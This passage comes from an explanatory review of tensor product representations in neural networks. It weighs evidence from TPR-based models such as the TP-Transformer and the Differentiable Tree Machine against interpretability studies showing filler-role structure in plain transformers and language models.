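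Human judges compared 120 pairs of summaries from each of two collections. On the WikiHow texts, they preferred the discrete-role model overall in 59 pairs and the plain transformer in 43, with 18 ties or disagreements. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. On the BBC articles, the split was closer, 52 to 48.

The translation experiments are better controlled. Soulos and colleagues kept the continuous roles, added the filler back, and widened the plain transformer's attention vectors until both models had about 74.4 million weights. They translated English into Turkish and Inuktitut, languages that express much of their grammar through suffixes, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

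With 1.3 million Turkish sentence pairs for training, role vectors raised the average of three runs from 7.5 to 8.44. With 4 million pairs the gain was 0.16, and with almost 29 million it was 0.36, each from a single run. For Inuktitut, with 1.3 million pairs, the gain was 0.93, or 1.34 if the training text was first split into stems and suffixes. (The introduction of the paper puts the Inuktitut gain at about 2.5, which doesn't match its own results.)

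Role vectors can help when data is scarce, but for Turkish, splitting words into stems and suffixes helped far more. It raised the plain transformer's translation score from 7.5 to 16.63 on the small training set, and adding role vectors then raised the score by only 0.26. Soulos and colleagues hoped that separating structure from content would help the model attach familiar suffixes to new stems, but overall translation scores don't measure that ability separately.

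In *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks*, Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues (2019) added a TPR layer to the language model BERT. First training the resulting model, HUBERT, on a related task raised its accuracy on five language tasks by 0.60 to 12.28 points, while for BERT alone the change ranged from −0.45 to 2.53. But HUBERT started from lower scores than BERT on four of the five tasks, and its results are the best of several transfer options, so the larger gains don't make it the better model overall.

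### How good is a plain transformer with better settings?

A small gain over a plain network matters less if simple changes to the plain network achieve more. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) investigated such changes, without using TPRs, in *The Devil is in the Detail*. They encoded the distance between two symbols instead of each symbol's absolute position, and they used the same weights in every layer. Sharing weights lets a network reuse a learned operation at any stage of a calculation, whereas layers with separate weights would each have to learn it.

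On the extrapolation test for place_value, where the task is to find a particular digit of a number, the two changes together raised accuracy from 12% to 75%. On add_or_sub, which covers addition and subtraction, accuracy rose from 89% to 97%. These figures are averages of five runs.

We can't compare these figures directly with the TP-Transformer's gain of 1.39 points, because Csordás and colleagues trained a separate network on each module, while Schlag and colleagues trained one network on all 56 modules and averaged its scores. The 12% starting point is also unusually low. Saxton and colleagues' plain transformer, trained on the whole dataset, had already reached about 69% on place_value, so training on other kinds of problems may help as much as the changes in design.

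Other tests support the broader point that people had underestimated plain transformers. In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that combine familiar words and structures in new ways. The published baseline's accuracy was 35%, but its training had stopped when performance on ordinary sentences no longer improved, while performance on new combinations was still rising. Training for longer raised accuracy to 65%, and further changes to the settings raised it to 81%. In the original setup, changing only the random seed, from 1 to 2, lowered accuracy to 2.5%.

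Almost all of these networks score near 100% on ordinary test problems, so differences in how well they generalize show up only in tests designed to measure them. One training run per model is also not enough for such a comparison. Even with better settings, Csordás and colleagues averaged only 20% on the hardest splits of CFQ, which involves turning questions into database queries, compared with 19% before.

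### Holding out combinations on purpose

The most striking results on new combinations come from the Differentiable Tree Machine, which Smolensky's group built to transform one tree into another. It stores each tree as a full TPR, with a separate role vector for every position (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*). The role vectors are all at right angles, so unbinding is exact.

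The machine has three operations, taken from the programming language Lisp. One extracts a tree's left subtree, one extracts its right subtree, and one joins two trees under a new root. In a TPR, each operation is a multiplication by fixed matrices that move fillers from one position to another. At each step, a small transformer computes how strongly to weight each operation and each tree in memory, and the machine stores the weighted mixture of the results as a new tree. Because the matrices are fixed, the transformer learns which operations to use without having to learn how to carry them out.

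Soulos and colleagues tested the machine on four synthetic tasks with 10,000 training examples each. Three involve converting between active or passive sentences and logical form. In the fourth, CAR-CDR-SEQ, the network has to carry out a sequence of one to four subtree extractions, represented by a single symbol. The lexical test uses adjectives that never appeared in training, and the structural test uses longer strings of adjectives and new tree positions. The baselines were a transformer, an LSTM and a tree-based version of each. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for the machine and the best baseline in each case.

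| Task | Tree machine, lexical | Best baseline, lexical | Tree machine, structural | Best baseline, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-CDR-SEQ | 94% | 66% | 93% | 74% |
| Active ↔ logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Passive ↔ logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Active and passive → logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The baselines scored 99% to 100% on ordinary test problems, but the plain transformer scored 0% on both kinds of new combination in all three language tasks.

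The theory of TPRs predicts the lexical result, because the machine can move an unfamiliar adjective's vector to its new position like any other vector. A plain transformer has to output the adjective, which it was never trained to do.

Structural accuracy depends much more on the hand-built operations than lexical accuracy does. When Soulos and colleagues let the machine learn the matrices for one of the tasks, lexical accuracy stayed at 99%, but structural accuracy dropped from 100% to 35%. That was still higher than the baselines, but a TPR and a suitable architecture were clearly not enough for the network to discover general tree operations. When the machine had to choose a single operation or tree at each step, instead of a mixture, accuracy fell below 10% even on the training data. This fits Smolensky's view that learning needs continuous vectors, even where the final solution is discrete.

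The machine can only handle tasks whose input and output are trees that share a vocabulary. It also needs a lot of memory, because a full TPR reserves space for every possible position in a tree, and a binary tree with ten levels below the root has 2,047 of them.

In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory problem by storing only the occupied tree positions. They number the positions so that every node in the root's left subtree has an even number. To extract that subtree, the machine keeps the even positions and halves their numbers, so 2 becomes 1 (the new root), 4 becomes 2 and 6 becomes 3. The new version also accepts ordinary sequences by treating each word as a tree with a single node.

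Soulos and colleagues compared the newer machine with plain networks and with hybrids of neural and symbolic methods, training all of them from scratch. They report that it did well on the widest range of new combinations, while other models were strong on particular kinds. It still had trouble generalizing on some tasks, and they note that the transformer choosing its operations can have the same weaknesses as any other transformer. The perfect scores on the 2023 tasks therefore don't extend to everything the newer machine can process.

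TPR-Attention, the full-product layer mentioned earlier, also beats plain networks on held-out combinations, but on a simpler task. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested it on descriptions of simple shapes from the dSprites dataset. The network receives two objects and the name of an attribute, and has to transfer that attribute from the second object to the first. For example, given a green square, a red heart and "color", it should produce a red square. In one version, red squares never appeared in training. Another version left out squares in one half of the image, and a third left out large objects in that half.

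The baselines were single layers of ordinary attention and of a residual network without attention. To make the comparison fair, all three models could start from a copy of the first object and only had to learn the change. In every test of the red-square experiment, TPR-Attention had the lowest error, averaged over five runs. It also kept an advantage after Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz added a component that mixed two attributes, such as shape and color, so that changing one also affected the other. They present the main results as curves of the training objective (the loss) rather than as percentages of correct answers, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other work.

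The task also suits the layer unusually well. TPR-Attention looks up the filler of a given role and binds it to a new role, which is almost exactly what transferring a color requires. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz caution that the advantage might not hold when several layers are stacked, as in practical transformers.

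## Are these models easier to interpret, and do plain transformers learn the same structure?

People can recognize patterns in the trained TP-Transformer and TP-N2F, but plain transformers contain similar patterns. The best evidence that a network relies on fillers and roles comes from an ordinary language model.

### Patterns in the trained models

To find out what the TP-Transformer had learned, Schlag and colleagues took 128 arithmetic problems and collected the role vectors that one randomly chosen head in the encoder's last layer produced at each position. They clustered these vectors into 20 groups and inspected the groups by hand. Some groups contained vectors for digits in numerators, and others contained vectors for digits in denominators.

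When one fraction was divided by another, the numerator and denominator roles in the second fraction switched. In (a/b)/(c/d), for example, d gets a numerator role, which makes mathematical sense because the expression equals (a × d)/(b × c). A head that only marked what comes after a slash wouldn't switch the roles. In another analysis, digits in a denominator attended to the division sign, but a numerator between two denominators did not.

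This is suggestive, but it covers one of the encoder's 48 heads, and the algorithm would have returned 20 groups whatever the vectors contained. Schlag and colleagues also didn't cluster the plain transformer's vectors for comparison.

In TP-N2F, words with similar meanings tend to share a filler. Chen and colleagues found that the encoder gave "increment" and "add" the same filler, and did the same for "consider", "given" and "you are given". The roles seemed to reflect what a phrase does in the question. One role marked what the program had to compute, and another marked the information it needed. One question used "a" twice with different meanings, and the two uses got the same role but different fillers.

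In the decoder, similar operations had similar unbinding vectors. Add, subtract, multiply and divide formed one cluster, and geometry operations formed another. The model wasn't given these groupings, but ordinary networks also learn similar vectors for similar words, so the clustering isn't specific to TPRs. The interpretation of the roles is more distinctive, but its only examples are two questions.

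Jiang and colleagues tested their summarization model with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some property from a network's vectors. These probes predicted features of the next word in the summary. Using the last layer's role vectors, they predicted its part of speech with an F1 score of 56.0 and its entity type, such as person, with a score of 42.2. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.) Using roles and fillers combined, they scored 74.5 on part of speech, compared with 73.3 for the plain transformer.

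The roles therefore contain a lot of grammatical information, as intended. The role choices are also easier to catalog because they are nearly all-or-nothing. But the roles contain some information about meaning too, and the built-in structure made parts of speech only 1.2 points easier to read out.

Clusters and probes show that information is present in a vector, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does would require changing a role vector and checking the answer. If the network uses the roles to tell the numerator from the denominator, swapping the two roles should make it compute 7/3 instead of 3/7. Schlag and colleagues write that the TP-Transformer has "learned and used" the distinction, but they tested only whether it had learned it.

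### The same partial results in both transformers

*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) compared the trained TP-Transformer with the plain transformer to find out whether the networks work out the parts of an expression separately, as a person would. For example, the vector at the plus sign in (x₁ + x₂)/x₃ might encode the sum x₁ + x₂.

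If a plus sign's vector encodes the sum, the vectors should be closer together for two problems with sums of 5 and 6 than for two with sums of 5 and 12. Russin and colleagues tested this on six kinds of expression, with about 200 problems each, by correlating the distance between two operator vectors with the difference between the two partial results.

| Correlation with | TP-Transformer | Plain transformer |
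|---|---|---|
| The operator's own result | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Another operator's result | 0.122 | 0.167 |

Both networks encode partial results at the matching operator about equally well. The correlations are modest, and Russin and colleagues describe the process as only partially compositional.

The table shows results for the query vectors. Keys, values and, in the TP-Transformer, role vectors gave qualitatively similar results. The result for role vectors fits poorly with the intended design, because a role should represent a position in the expression, and the value of a sum is content, not a position.

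The TP-Transformer solved about 83% of the dataset's mixed arithmetic problems, compared with 61% for the plain transformer. But it had trained for 1.7 million steps and the plain transformer for only 700,000, so this isn't a fair test of the two designs. The gap also wasn't consistent across Russin and colleagues' own problems. On x₁ + x₂ × x₃, the TP-Transformer scored 92% and the plain transformer 38%. When a division was added, as in (x₁ + x₂ × x₃)/x₄, the plain transformer scored 98.5% and the TP-Transformer 89.5%.

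The correlations for the expression x₁ + x₂ × x₃ were also only loosely related to performance. The plain transformer got most of the answers wrong, even though its vectors reflected the product better than the TP-Transformer's did (0.251 compared with 0.132). Its vectors reflected the final sum less well.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, describes a much more ambitious test. Its method, DISCOVER, checks whether a TPR can replace the vectors of a network that has no TPRs built in.

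The researcher first guesses which fillers and roles an input contains. For the list Q, M, Z, the fillers could be the letters and the roles "first", "second" and "third". DISCOVER then learns a vector for every filler and role, along with a matrix W and a constant vector b, so that

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

comes as close as possible to the network's own vector for that input. W allows for the network storing the same structure in rotated or stretched form. Finally, the researcher feeds the equation's output to the rest of the network in place of the original vector. If the network still gives the right answers, the TPR has captured what it needs.

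McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. They tried four architectures, including a plain transformer. Roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list worked in every case, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3%. Giving every letter the same role worked poorly, as expected on tasks where order matters.

The choice of roles mattered more than their number. Identifying a letter's position by its two neighbors always worked less well than counting from both ends, even though the first method allows 729 roles and the second only 21.

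They then studied seven language models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. In each, they examined the vector at the period after a list or sentence, where information about all the preceding words could accumulate. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from this vector, then gave the decoder the TPR version of the vector instead. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", accuracy was 100% for every model. For lists, the TPR did about as well as the original vectors.

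With more complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate on the TPR than on the vectors it had trained on. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy was 71% on the original vectors and 96% on the TPR. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model contains a noisy version of a structure that the TPR makes exact. They may be right, but the TPR also gets the correct words as input and leaves out everything else the vector contains, so it's not surprising that the TPR is easier to decode.

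More importantly, the decoder was new, so these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced its vectors for the varying part of the prompt, at every position and in all 25 layers, and had it generate answers from the replacements. Its accuracy stayed close to normal on every task, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

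This worked best when the equation for each word included all the preceding words, and when each role described the positions of both the earlier word and the current one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" then includes "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". The code task needed 3,771 such roles. The hypothesis being tested is therefore much more elaborate than one with roles like "numerator" and "denominator", and people had to supply it.

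### Moving a word to another role

Because a TPR is a sum, one can edit it by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. McCoy and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS's own vectors for the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it as a modifier of the subject. If the model represents the sentence as a TPR, it should respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

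This is the kind of test missing from the work on the TP-Transformer's roles, and it usually succeeded. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The edits that changed an item's role included these:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
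| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause to another noun | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase to another noun | 89.2% |

When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vectors, and not the traces it had left at other positions, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word but spread information about its structural position across the text.

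An edit like this might only change word order, so McCoy and colleagues also compared sentences in which the same shift in word order has different grammatical effects. Moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place takes it from "tutor" to "librarian" in both of these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In the first sentence, "librarian" is the object of the verb. In the second, it belongs to a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits only changed word order, an edit computed for one sentence should work in the other. With prepositional phrases like these, mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time and matching edits at least 94%. But with relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time. The roles therefore reflect grammar, but in some constructions they don't separate it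 cleanly from word order.

### Leaving combinations out

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines fillers with roles. The network could instead have an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same possibility with "John-agent" and "John-patient". McCoy and colleagues built a network that works this way, and DISCOVER fitted it very well.

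They therefore left some pairs out when fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in other positions but never as a subject. The equation is then used to predict the vector for a sentence with "scientist" as its subject, which can only work if the network represents "scientist" and "subject" in a reusable way. On the network with unrelated vectors, DISCOVER failed this test completely.

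It succeeded on most of the ordinary networks. The baseline was demanding. It was the accuracy the equation would get by placing all the familiar pairs correctly and guessing how to arrange the n leftover fillers, which is 1/n!, or one in six for three fillers. DISCOVER was well above this baseline for larger numbers of unseen pairs in the period vectors of all seven language models (except in some of their first layers) and in five of GPT-OSS's six tasks.

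The method failed only on arithmetic. On the examples used to tune the fit, which had two unseen pairs each, accuracy was 43%, below the 50% baseline, while the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. This is surprising because Schlag and colleagues designed the TP-Transformer for this field. The method may have failed because vectors in arithmetic problems also contain partial results, as Russin and colleagues found, and a product of two numbers isn't a sum of separate contributions from each.

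The results for the period vectors also depended on a penalty that discouraged long filler and role vectors. For the three language models used to tune the penalty, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0% without it and between 86% and 90% with it. Long vectors let DISCOVER memorize each pair separately, even when a more systematic solution exists. The penalty makes this harder but can't create regularities that the network's vectors lack.

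DISCOVER can't identify the exact form of binding. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine fillers and roles in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, which compress each pair into a vector of the original length. McCoy and colleagues note that the major ones are all special cases of their equation, each with a suitable W. The TP-Transformer's element-by-element product is also a special case, because W can pick out the diagonal of the tensor product. The results therefore support the whole family of codes that multiply fillers with roles and add the products. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute tensor products as an intermediate step in producing these vectors.

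### Squares and colors in Othello

A different group found related structure in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that plays the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that a linear probe can read the state of the board from its vectors. That probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of square (64 in all) and state (empty, current player's piece, or opponent's piece).

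Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns a role vector r for each square and a filler vector f for each state. It maps OthelloGPT's vector to a matrix B, then scores each combination as

rᵀBf.

With role vectors of 52 numbers and filler vectors of two, the probe decoded the board with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and states gave only 85% accuracy, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the reduction in parameters. About 60% of the squares with the most similar role vectors were also neighbors on the board. The share was much lower for control probes trained on random codes or random boards.

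Lee and colleagues also edited OthelloGPT's vectors to change the contents of squares, and its predicted moves then matched the new board almost perfectly. But they tuned the strength of the edit separately for each example, and edits based on the plain linear probe worked about as well. They explicitly decline to claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a TPR. They found that a list of separate directions, which interpretability researchers often look for, can have a filler–role structure that isn't apparent from the list.

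### Support for the theory, less need for the design

This supports Smolensky's theory of how networks represent structure. In 1990 he predicted that if networks ever learned to represent structure, "we will still need to *explain* how the representation is done", and that TPRs would help. TPRs now describe the vectors of networks that weren't designed to use them.

The same evidence weakens the case for building TPRs in. If plain transformers learn to bind fillers to roles, a designer needs some other reason to add role vectors. It also weakens the claim that models with built-in TPRs are easier to interpret, since the edits to GPT-OSS are a stronger test than anything Schlag and colleagues did with the TP-Transformer's roles. Built-in roles do have the practical advantage that researchers can read them directly from the network. For GPT-OSS, researchers had to guess the roles, and the analysis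 took over 3,000 GPU hours.

McCoy and colleagues still think built-in structure might help networks learn good representations from less data, or correct flaws in the ones they develop on their own. The first suggestion fits the translation experiments, where role vectors helped most with the smallest Turkish training set. But McCoy and colleagues didn't run DISCOVER on a TP-Transformer, so it's unknown whether built-in roles produce a cleaner structure than training alone.

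Smolensky's work has also moved toward explaining plain transformers. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), he and his colleagues wrote symbolic programs and translated them into transformer weights. This shows that a transformer can process symbols this way, but not that trained transformers do.

Even a network with systematic representations may not behave systematically. McCoy and colleagues left pairs out only when they fitted their equation, after the networks had already trained on all kinds of combinations. A network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may still make mistakes when the word appears as an object, and McCoy and colleagues cite many studies in which networks fail this way.

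They suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for combinations they have encountered. Their analogy is word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But each word's vector is a separate entry in a table, so if "queen" never appeared in training, its entry would be meaningless, even if the other vectors followed regular patterns.

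Nobody has yet shown that this explains the failures of transformers, which compute most of their vectors instead of looking them up. If it does, training can produce the structure Smolensky described, but that would not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity follow from the architecture. One could test the explanation by leaving combinations out of a network's own training and checking whether its vectors for them still fit the equation.
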